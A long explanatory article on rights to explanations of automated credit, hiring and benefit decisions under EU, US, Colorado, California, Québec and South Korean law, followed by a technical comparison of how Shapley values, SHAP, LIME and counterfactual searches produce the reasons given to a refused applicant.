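Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that organisations base on the output of high-risk AI systems. It covers most of the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those used to assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants and decide on public benefits. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86* (agentliability-eu.pages.dev) points out that this duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The supplier only has to give the deployer the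 information it needs.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so refused borrowers will gain little from it. A job applicant whom a recruiter rejects after looking at a software ranking stands to gain more, because the recruiter's involvement can keep the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR and hiring has no equivalent of the Consumer Credit Directive. Article 86 also covers only AI systems. If the invented bank's staff had set the points for late payments by hand, its formula might not count as an AI system, but the GDPR and the credit directive would still apply.

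The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, had postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. These sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements the systems must meet, and the duties of suppliers and deployers. The National Law Review lists credit assessment and employment among the affected uses. The omnibus does not change Article 86 or its starting date.

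Formally, people have had the right since August 2026, but in practice it depends on the postponed sections. Section 1 classifies Annex III systems as "high-risk". Section 2 requires the supplier to inform the deployer, and Section 3 requires the deployer to tell people that it is using such a system on them. Until December 2027, a rejected job applicant may have a right to ask about the software even though nobody has to tell her it was used.

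The transitional rule in Article 111 is a more serious obstacle. Under the omnibus's amended wording, if a high-risk system is already on the market when the high-risk chapter starts to apply, the Act covers its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date. The chapter starts to apply to Annex III systems in December 2027, and every such system in use today was on the market before then. On this wording it is hard to see how anyone could enforce Article 86 against a private company now. Article 111 contains no exception for Article 86, though a claimant could argue that lawmakers justified the delay by the lack of technical standards and national authorities, and that an employer needs neither to explain why it rejected someone. Supervision is also patchy. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a commentary by the Future of Privacy Forum, reports that several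 member states had yet to appoint the authorities responsible for certain AI systems.

Some people may have to wait until long after December 2027 for a right to an explanation, because the European Union extended the exemption to later copies of the same type and model. For example, a lender that buys a scoring product in 2028 could owe no explanation under Article 86 if the product first went on sale in 2025 and its design has stayed the same. The exemption could be lost if refitting the model to newer repayment records counts as a significant change. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

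### Will Article 22 change?

The GDPR may change as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law that is separate from the AI omnibus. It would replace the right in Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may take them. A firm could rely on the contract ground even if a human could have taken the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

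EDRi also objected to a proposal that would let organisations refuse access requests, or charge for them, on the ground that the person is not exclusively pursuing data protection purposes. The proposal could affect explanations more directly than the new Article 22, because the right in Article 15(1)(h) is part of the right of access. Someone who asks a bank why it turned down their loan application usually wants the loan, or wants to know whether to sue, so the bank could refuse the request or charge for it.

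The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council, seem to have little interest in the proposed change to Article 22. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early Council text that appeared to have dropped it. The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, a report for privacy professionals, describes amendments on sensitive data, AI training and cookies but mentions none to Article 22. The institutions can start negotiating once the Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until they agree on a new text, the 2016 wording and the CJEU's reading of it remain the law.

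| Provision | When it applies | What the person receives | On request? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which another firm draws strongly | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in concise and intelligible form | Yes | 25 May 2018 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Hosting service restricts content, payments or an account as illegal or against its terms, with or without automation | Facts, legal or contractual ground, any use of automated means, ways to challenge | No | 17 February 2024 |
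| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data | Explanation of the assessment, its logic and risks, and its effect on the decision; review by the lender | Yes | 20 November 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Automated system takes or supports a decision about a platform worker | Oral or written explanation and a contact person; written reasons for serious decisions | Written reasons for serious decisions: no; otherwise yes | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
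| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on output from a listed high-risk AI system, with significant effects the person considers harmful | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | Yes | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice hardly before 2 December 2027 |

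## What must people be told under the laws of the United States and other countries?

In the United States, a lender has to write to a refused borrower without waiting for her to ask, while under most of the European rules she has to request an explanation. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating, and two years later it added a duty to give refused applicants reasons. The Senate committee behind the change expected that lenders would discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, and that applicants could correct mistakes and learn how to qualify. The duty applies whether a loan officer or a model made the decision, so it doesn't depend on whether the decision was "solely" automated.

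### The adverse action notice

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The notice must either give the reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. Lenders must also give notice when they close an existing account or worsen its terms, with some exceptions.

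Under Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or tell the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score, so "You scored 440 and needed 480" would not be enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that the lender may not leave out a principal one. The lender must name the real factor (the commentary's example is the age of a car) even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that giving more than four is unlikely to help. It also allows several methods of identifying the principal factors.

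However, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. According to the commentary, the lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The complainant in Hesse who asked what a flat has to do with finances would get no answer from such a notice. An applicant can guess that longer residence is better, but if the notice listed "number of bank accounts", she would not know whether to open or close one.

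A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender, employer, insurer or landlord bases an unfavourable decision at least partly on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file. The decision-maker must name the bureau and state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. It must also tell the person that she has 60 days to request a free copy of the report and can dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete. If it used a credit score, it must disclose the score, the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if recent credit enquiries were among them.

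Those key factors explain only the bureau's score, so under the commentary on Regulation B, listing them does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal. A refused borrower may therefore receive two sets of reasons in one letter. This is more than the Austrian phone operator gave CK, but the letter may not make clear which set to act on.

### What if the lender cannot explain its own model?

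In Circular 2022-03, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own model is no defence. The agency warned that lenders who use separate methods to approximate a model's reasons after the fact must be able to validate those approximations, which may be impossible with some models.

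Regulation B includes a sample form that lists common reasons for a lender to tick. In Circular 2023-03, the agency said that lenders may not tick the closest reason if it does not describe the real one. If a model lowered an applicant's score because of her profession, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably be inadequate. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped would likewise have to be more specific than "purchasing history", perhaps by naming the type of business or what he bought there.

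On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Lenders must still give reasons, because the circulars only interpreted that duty. The act still requires specific reasons, the regulation rules out vague ones, and the commentary requires lenders to disclose the factors they actually considered. The instructions to the sample form already warned lenders against ticking the closest item. Applicants can also sue without the agency's help, for their actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. But the withdrawal removed a clear public warning to lenders about complex models, and the agency may now be less interested in pursuing those that test the limits.

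In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B's rules on discrimination. The amendments grew out of a November 2025 proposal to end liability for lending rules that disadvantage a protected group unintentionally, narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restrict credit programmes reserved for disadvantaged groups. The proposal did not change the section on notices and reasons, but reasons are less useful to an applicant who can no longer use them to support a claim of unintentional discrimination. If a lender counts length of residence and this mostly hurts one ethnic group, an applicant may learn the factor from her notice but have no federal credit rule under which to object to it.

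### Colorado's new law

Federal law gives rejected job applicants and tenants no general right to reasons, and they may be told nothing if no consumer report was involved. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* will start to fill that gap when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, although many insurers and health-care organisations have their own arrangements. It replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. The law firm Davis Polk calls the new act decidedly narrower because it drops the old one's compulsory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care.

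The act applies when software output "materially influences" a decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. An employee's signature on the letter therefore doesn't exempt a decision. The software doesn't have to use machine learning, so the invented bank's formula would probably count even if its staff had set every point value by hand. The US Chamber of Commerce wants Colorado to exempt tools that only apply cut-offs set by people.

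It can be hard to show that a score influenced a human reviewer. The state's October draft of the implementing rules would presume influence whenever the reviewer saw an output about the person and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on the Chamber's behalf that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer may reach the same result independently. That can happen, but the organisation holds the records and can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review.

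Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the organisation must provide:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it
- a simple way to request more information, including the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used
- an explanation of her rights to correct data and obtain a human review

This list does not include reasons. The 2024 act required organisations to disclose the principal reasons for a decision, but under the new act's wording a bank could arguably describe the software's role without revealing what counted against the applicant.

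The state attorney general's department, the Colorado Department of Law, has proposed restoring the requirement to give reasons through its rule-making power. Its August draft, the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, would require organisations to give the principal reasons specifically and accurately. If a score was among those reasons, they would have to disclose it along with the underlying data. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord who charges a tenant a higher deposit has to tell her that she scored 82 out of 100 for the risk of property damage, based on her rental history and credit score. An organisation that could not explain how the software influenced the decision would be breaking the law. The draft would make binding in Colorado much of what the CFPB had withdrawn as guidance.

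The department has since adopted its rules. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that they expressly cover decisions about existing loans and specify when a company can decline a request for human review. The drafts indicate the department's thinking, but the adopted rules may differ in the details.

### Corrections and human review in Colorado

The act lets people correct facts but not opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant at the invented bank could have a stranger's late payment removed from her record, but she could not demand a better score because she thinks 440 is too low. Under the August draft, her word would be enough to establish that the late payment was a mistake if the bank got the information from someone else and had no documents to support it. The bank would have to suspend the refusal where possible and correct the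 record. If she asked for reconsideration, it would also have to run the decision again and send her the result.

To correct a record, she also has to find out where it came from. The drafts would require organisations to name each source of personal data, including data brokers that passed it along. Crenshaw considers this unworkable for organisations with many suppliers and proposes naming only categories, such as "public records". A category would be of little use to her, because she would not know whom to contact. Under the Chamber's fallback proposal, organisations would name whoever supplied the data to them directly, so she would at least know whom to contact first.

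She can also ask for a human review, but the bank has to offer one only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority and training to change the decision, and must consider the available primary evidence and not simply defer to the software. Under the August draft, someone other than the original decision-maker should conduct the review if feasible, and the reviewer could not use automated decision software to help. Whether a review is commercially reasonable would depend on factors including its cost, the organisation's size and the harm to the person. The draft presumes that a review is commercially reasonable for severe and irreversible denials of a basic need, such as housing.

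Two of the draft's examples show how much the scope of a review could vary. In the first, a property company declines to renew a tenant's lease because of past violations, and she has evidence that investigators cleared her of some of them. The software never had that information, so the reviewer has to consider it. In the second, a shop refuses someone a store card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked and that the applicant's credit score was below the threshold, and does not have to consider anything else. The second kind of review would detect a malfunction, but it would not help a person who thinks the threshold or one of the features is unfair.

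Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. For the 2026–27 budget year, the Colorado General Assembly provided $46,190 and assumed the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. Many organisations may reasonably conclude that nobody will check their letters. Federal credit law is stronger in this respect because a refused borrower can go to court herself.

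### How California differs

California's regulations on automated decisions, issued under its consumer privacy act, also start to apply on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares them with Colorado's law:

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Organisations of any size, including nonprofits | Businesses with revenue above roughly 28 million dollars, data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing data |
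| Role of the software | Materially influences the decision | Makes the decision without human involvement |
| Notice before the decision | That the organisation uses such software; a public posting is enough | How the software works, the right to opt out and how the business would decide instead |
| Information afterwards | Sent within 30 days of an adverse outcome; more on request | On request: the software's purpose, how it processed the person's data, its output and how the business used the output |
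| Ways to object | Correction of data; human review where commercially reasonable | An opt-out in advance or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, with exceptions |

Under California's regulations, a person who asks can learn more about how the software handled her data than Colorado's act itself guarantees. But a business can avoid the regulations by involving a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision; merely signing off on the output is not enough. If a recruiter meets this test and rejects a job applicant after considering a low software score, the applicant has no right under these regulations to an explanation of the score.

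Loan applicants will gain less from California's regulations than their wording implies. The regulations list lending as a covered decision, but the state's privacy act exempts personal information governed by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial institutions' customer data. Most people turned down by a Californian bank will still learn the reasons mainly from the federal notice.

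### Québec and South Korea

Québec's Law 25 has applied to automated decisions since September 2023. A business that bases a decision exclusively on automated processing of personal information must tell the person so no later than when it announces the decision. If she asks, it must disclose the personal information it used, the reasons and principal factors behind the decision, and her right to correct the information. The business must also give her a chance to present her views to an employee who can review the decision. The law applies even if the decision has no significant effect on her. But like Article 22 of the GDPR, it doesn't cover decisions in which a person plays a real part.

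South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, treats AI used in loan screening and hiring as potentially "high-impact". Companies that provide high-impact AI must plan how to explain its results and the main criteria behind them, and give an overview of the training data, as far as technically feasible. That qualification makes the duty weaker than the American one, which does not excuse a lender whose model is too complex to explain. For fully automated decisions, the country's Personal Information Protection Act is probably more useful to South Koreans, because it has let individuals request an explanation since March 2024.

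### Two letters to the applicant

Suppose the invented bank is in Denver, counts in dollars and took the two late payments from a credit bureau's report. In January 2027 it refuses the applicant who scored 440. To comply with federal law, it could write:

> We cannot approve your loan application. The principal reasons are:
>
> - Excessive obligations in relation to income
> - Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others
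>
> Our decision was based in part on a report from Example Credit Bureau, whose address and telephone number are below. The bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. You can get a free copy of your report from the bureau within 60 days and dispute any inaccurate or incomplete information.

The letter would also include a standard notice about discrimination and the address of the bank's federal regulator. Both reasons come from the sample form, which is fine here because they are the real reasons. She can check the report for the late payments, but she doesn't learn that there were two, or that she lost more than twice as many points for her debts as for the late payments.

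Colorado allows the bank to use its federal notice for the state disclosure as well, provided the notice also meets the state's requirements. AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, described sending a separate Colorado disclosure alongside the federal notice as the least burdensome way to comply. That second letter could read:

> We used an automated scoring system to assess your application. It calculated a score from your income, debt repayments, late payments and time at your current address, and compared the score with our minimum. An employee checked your data but could not change the result. Our website lists the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. You can request the personal data we used and ask us to correct factual mistakes. You can also ask for a review by a trained employee who has the authority to change the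 decision, to the extent this is commercially reasonable.

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules would have let lenders leave out the first paragraph if they had sent a proper federal notice. The act does not clearly allow this, so a cautious bank would keep the paragraph. Both drafts also treated scores as personal data that people can request. If the adopted rules do the same, the applicant can get her score of 440 by asking. Neither federal law nor Colorado's act expressly requires the bank to tell her that she needed 480, or that she would have got the loan without the late payments.

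## How are reasons drawn from a model?

The Denver bank's letter listed the applicant's debts before her late payments, which is the order a bank gets by comparing her with someone who has no debts or late payments. But few loan applicants have no debts, and compared with an average applicant, her late payments lower her score more than her debts do. The bank has to decide whom to compare her with before it can rank the reasons for its decision. If its model is opaque, it also has to decide how to calculate each factor's effect on her score.

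### Comparing her points with other people's

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on Regulation B's notice rules, describes two ways to find the principal reasons for a low credit score. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and selects the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below it. One method uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for those whose total score was at or slightly above the passing score. Lenders may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

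Suppose the invented bank's average applicant earns 3,000 euros a month, spends 30% of it on debt repayments, has 0.4 late payments and has spent six years at the same address. Applicants who only just pass earn 2,600 euros on average, spend 38% of it on debt repayments, have 0.6 late payments and have spent one year at the same address. A third option for lenders is to compare a refused applicant with the best possible values, or nearly the best. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes this as common practice. The bank's formula has no highest income, so suppose that the bank stops counting income above 6,000 euros.

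| Her points compared with | All applicants | Applicants who just pass | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | −40 | −35 | −50 |
| Debt repayments | −30 | −6 | −120 |
| Income | −20 | −4 | −140 |
| Time at address | −20 | +5 | −40 |
| Total | −110 | −40 | −350 |

Every figure is correct. If the bank gives two reasons, it would name late payments and debts using either of the first two columns, although debts hardly matter in the second. Using the third, it would name income and debts. If the late payments were really a stranger's, a letter naming income and debts would give her no reason to check the payment record. It is also doubtful whether the third comparison gives "substantially similar" results in her case.

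A bank could avoid the problem here by naming all four factors, but a lender with hundreds of features can't do that.

The applicant's two years at her address count against her in the first column but for her in the second, because the people who just pass in this example have mostly moved recently and made up the points elsewhere. A letter that compared her with them would not mention her address, even though she would have got the loan if she had lived there eight years longer.

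Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a benchmark applicant close to the approval line. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant rather than approving her, and Congress wanted applicants to learn where they fell short. Comparing her with a benchmark far from that line mixes what she needed for approval with improvements that approval didn't require. In the worked example by Nair and colleagues, the lender approves anyone whose risk of default is at most 25%, but the benchmark applicant's risk is 1.6%.

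The reasons given for a refusal can depend on which people near the approval line the applicant is compared with. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had just passed. They first picked the 50 at random, then picked those whose records the model treated as most similar to the applicant's. This switch changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants, while replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed it for about 7%.

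Sudjianto and Burakov describe one applicant who had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of her available card credit. When she was compared with the random group, the overdue account was by far the main reason, and her card use counted slightly in her favour. But everyone in the similar group had also paid late, and they used only 27% of their card credit on average, so her card use became the main reason in that comparison. They chose this case because the change was unusually large. She could use the first answer to find the entry most worth checking for a mistake, and the second to see how people with similar payment problems still got credit.

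### Dividing the score among features

The invented bank's formula only adds and subtracts, but in many models the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose the bank deducted another 30 points from anyone who had both a debt ratio above 35% and a late payment. The applicant would lose those points because of the combination, and the bank would have to decide how to divide them between the debt ratio and the late payment.

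The usual method is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a joint venture among its participants. For feature $k$ it is

$$\phi_k=\sum_{S\subseteq K\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|K|-|S|-1)!}{|K|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{k\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $K$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of features without $k$, and $v(S)$ is the score when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. The bracket is the change in the score when feature $k$ also switches to her value. The fraction makes the sum an average over every order in which the features could switch.

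Suppose the applicant has a 40% debt ratio and two late payments, while a reference person has a 30% debt ratio and no late payments. Switching the debt ratio to the applicant's value first lowers the score by 30 points, and adding her late payments then lowers it by 80, which is 50 plus an extra 30 for the combination. Adding the late payments first lowers the score by 50, and switching the debt ratio then lowers it by 60, which is 30 plus the same extra 30. Averaging the two orders attributes 45 points to debts and 65 to late payments, so the extra 30 points are split equally between them.

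Without the extra rule, the order makes no difference. Each feature's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference. With the average applicant as the reference, her late payments contribute −25 × (2 − 0.4) = −40 points, as in the first column of the table. For a simple scorecard, the commentary's method and the Shapley value are the same calculation, so both depend on the choice of reference.

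Splitting a joint effect equally between factors can keep an important one out of the reasons given to an applicant. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 units of risk, but neither adds any alone. Missed payments independently add 3 units and recent credit enquiries 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 units each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. But correcting the figure for credit use alone would remove 4 units, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If that figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

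Ranking features by how much correcting each one alone changes the result would solve this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when *either* of two features is bad, and both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear to matter. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't offer a replacement rule. They conclude that a lender using Shapley values should have to explain why dividing joint effects among features is the right way to choose what to disclose.

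### SHAP and LIME

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies the Shapley value to machine-learning models. As Nair and colleagues describe it, SHAP fills in each missing feature by averaging the model's output over people who share the applicant's values for the features already included, rather than using a single reference person. This takes a lot of computation, so developers generally use approximations. Nair and colleagues, who worked at the American bank Wells Fargo, instead use *Baseline Shapley*, which compares the applicant with one approved profile. This method needs 16 runs of the model for four features and about a million for twenty. Wells Fargo later applied for a patent on the procedure.

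LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in 2016, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The weights in that formula are the explanation. For the invented bank, LIME would roughly recover the weights in the bank's own formula, such as −25 per late payment and 0.04 per euro of income.

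The applicant can see from these weights how much one more late payment would count against her, but not how much her existing ones contributed to the refusal. The order of the weights also depends on the units. Late payments have the largest weight if the bank measures income in euros, but income comes first, with a weight of 40, if the bank measures it in thousands of euros. Developers can put features on a common scale, but they have to choose the scale.

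The result also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. For someone who has lived at an address for eight years, a narrow neighbourhood gives 5 points per extra year. A wider one gives a lower figure because it includes people past the ten-year limit, who gain nothing from another year. Nair and colleagues consider LIME unsuitable for refusals when the approved reference is far from the applicant and a straight line fits the model poorly between them.

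### What correlated features do to the shares

Features in credit data often overlap. Nair and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated credit card records with three measures of overdue debt. For one refused applicant, these measures accounted for 31%, 29% and 17% of the gap to the approved profile, and the age of her credit history accounted for 27%. A letter with three reasons would have named overdue debt twice. When the researchers treated the three measures as one feature, it accounted for 76%. A lender could split overdue debt into so many columns that none had a large enough share to appear among the main reasons.

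Correlation also affects how SHAP fills in missing features. Suppose the bank's applicants with two late payments have an average debt ratio of 36%, compared with 30% for everyone, and those with a 40% debt ratio average 0.8 late payments. Income and time at the address are unrelated to either. When SHAP switches on the applicant's late payments first, it fills in a debt ratio of 36% instead of 30%, so it attributes some of the points she loses for her debts to her late payments. The reverse happens when it switches on her debts first. On average, late payments now account for 44 points and debts for 26, instead of 40 and 30, even though the bank's formula is the same and contains no interactions. *GRANITE* (2026) makes the general point that dependence between features is enough to make attribution methods disagree.

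Replacing features one at a time avoids that shift but can produce impossible records. For example, card balance, credit limit and the share of the limit in use are linked by arithmetic, so one cannot change while the other two stay the same. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore change all three together. LIME has a similar problem. If its altered copies vary each feature independently, many are implausible, but if linked features vary together, the fitted formula cannot reliably separate their effects.

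The results also depend on what the bank counts as a feature. Suppose the bank explains the score in terms of income and repayments in euros, without the debt ratio, and compares the applicant with someone who earns 3,000 euros and repays 900. The applicant's lower income reduces her score both directly and by raising her debt ratio. Shapley values give 39 points to income and 11 to repayments, instead of 20 to income and 30 to the debt ratio. The two main reasons change from late payments and debts to late payments and income, although every applicant's score stays the same. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found a similar effect in census data, where grouping ages into ranges changed how important a person's age appeared. That could hide age discrimination from someone relying on the explanation to detect it.

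### Searching for a different outcome

A counterfactual explanation requires a search. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, sets it up as an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's record, $x'$ an altered record, $f(x')$ the score the model gives it, and $y'$ the target score. The first term penalises altered records that miss the target, and the second penalises those that differ a lot from hers. The computer repeats the search with increasing values of $\lambda$ until the score is close enough to the target. As written, the first term also penalises scores above the target, so a bank that only requires a score of at least 480 would have to adjust that term.

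The distance $d$ adds up the changes in all the features, after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of people's values from the middle value. A distance measure that uses MAD tends to favour answers that change only a few features, and these answers are easier to put in a letter.

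Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell tested different distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They searched for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. With unscaled squared differences, the search raised one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. With the scaled distance above, it left the grades unchanged and raised the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

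The scaled distance can also fail. If the invented bank's applicants have 0.4 late payments on average, at least 60% of them have none, so the median absolute deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. The bank would have to choose another scale for late payments, and its choice would affect the result. If one late payment counts as much as 400 euros of income, clearing both is a smaller change than earning 1,000 euros more, but if it counts as much as 600 euros, the raise is the smaller change. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* points out that such scales come from the lender's data and don't measure how hard a change would be for a particular person.

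The search can return several answers for the applicant, who needs 40 more points:

| Altered record | Score | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| No late payments | 490 | Both entries prove to be mistakes, or a year passes without new ones |
| One late payment and a debt ratio of 35% | 480 | One entry goes, and she cuts her repayments from 1,000 to 875 euros |
| One late payment and five years at the address | 480 | She stays three more years and pays late once in the last of them |
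| Income of 3,500 euros and a debt ratio of 40% | 480 | She earns 1,000 euros more and takes on 400 euros more in repayments |
| Income of 3,000 euros and repayments of 1,000 euros | 480 | She earns 500 euros more |

The third and fourth answers are arithmetically correct but make strange advice. The search treats features as independent, but in practice changing one can change another. A higher income also lowers her debt ratio, so a search that holds the ratio at 40% returns a raise twice as large as she needs.

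Ignoring causes can also make advice too optimistic. If she has to move house for a job that pays 3,000 euros, she loses the 10 points for her current address and ends up with 470 points. *The Hidden Assumptions* describes the same problem with length of employment. Moving to a better-paid job resets the length of employment, so an applicant who follows advice to earn more may fail again, while someone who waits for a raise may need less extra income than the lender said.

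Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell acknowledge that they ignore causes, arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and explain, and that when the aim is to find mistakes in someone's data, it is reasonable to treat them as independent. Treating mistakes as independent is sensible for two separate entries in a file, but less so when the lender calculates one feature from another. Suppose the applicant really earns 3,000 euros but the bank recorded 2,500. Correcting the income also corrects the debt ratio, and she passes. A letter saying she needed 3,500 euros would wrongly suggest that the mistake made no difference.

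### Changes a person can make

Later researchers tried to make the search more realistic. Ustun and colleagues restricted it to features that people can change, and let the developer set limits on each change and specify how hard it is. Karimi and colleagues searched for actions instead of altered records, and used a causal model to work out what else each action would affect. For the applicant, the first approach would rule out a younger age or an earlier move to her address, while the second would find the 500-euro raise. Both need information that the bank's model does not contain. Somebody has to decide which changes are possible and how hard they are, and moving or changing jobs is much harder for some people than for others.

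Excluding features that people cannot change can hide grounds for objecting to a decision. In the law school example, the search found that some Black students would have received an average prediction if they had scored higher on the exam *and* been white. A search limited to changes people can make would have reported only the exam score and hidden the model's dependence on race. Even an unrestricted search can miss this kind of dependence. It never changed the race of white students, although their predictions came from the same model. According to *The Hidden Assumptions*, an explanation that lists only the easiest changes may lead people to believe that the outcome was under their control when it was not.

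A single target can also be misleading if further change in the same direction does not always help. *The Hidden Assumptions* gives the example of a model that scores people with two to four years in their job higher than those with five or more. Someone told to stay longer could stay too long. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, distinguish counterfactuals that name one exact value from those that give a range. The invented bank could say that it would approve the applicant with at most one late payment and a debt ratio of 35% or less, provided that her income and her years at the address did not fall. This range is easier to aim for than exactly 35%. But some methods that produce ranges do not guarantee that every combination inside the range will succeed, so a lender would have to check this before promising approval.

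"Approved" may be too vague a target. The changes that would get an applicant a loan at 12% interest may differ from those needed for one at 6%. *The Hidden Assumptions* warns that a lender could choose the rate that earns it the most and explain only how to qualify at that rate. The applicant might not realise that a cheaper loan was possible.

### How much do the methods disagree?

Krishna and colleagues measured how often attribution methods gave different reasons for the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that, across six methods and four benchmarks, they found median rank correlations below 0.5 for methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. A rank correlation of 1 means two methods put the features in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. A refused applicant could therefore get noticeably different reasons depending on which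 software the lender used.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that much of this disagreement is unsurprising, because the methods calculate different quantities. LIME's slopes and SHAP's shares differ even for the invented bank's simple formula, and neither is a mistake. A method that gives a different order each time it runs with the same reference and settings is more worrying, because it is unstable. This is a fair defence of the methods, but it does not help someone whose letter lists "principal reasons" without stating which quantity the lender calculated.

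Reasons can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made the same prediction about the same person. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of these pairs differed on at least one of the three most important features, though only 8% had none of the three in common. Disagreement was more common when one model was linear and the other used decision trees. Each set of reasons can be correct for its own model. So if two banks refuse the applicant, the first bank's reasons may not apply at the second.

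Because many answers are defensible, a lender could try several methods and send the reasons least likely to lead to a complaint. If the invented bank doubted its late-payment records, it could put income and debts first by comparing the applicant's points with the maximum. It would have less room to do this if it had to commit to the method, the features and the reference group before refusing anyone, and name the reference group in the letter. The applicant would then know that "late payments" meant 35 points fewer than people who had just passed.

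## How can anyone tell whether the stated reasons are the real ones?

Even if a bank commits to a method and reference group in advance, the applicant has to trust that it calculated her reasons properly and used the same model it had used to refuse her. In the Austrian case, the score D&B explained to CK was apparently different from the one used to refuse her.

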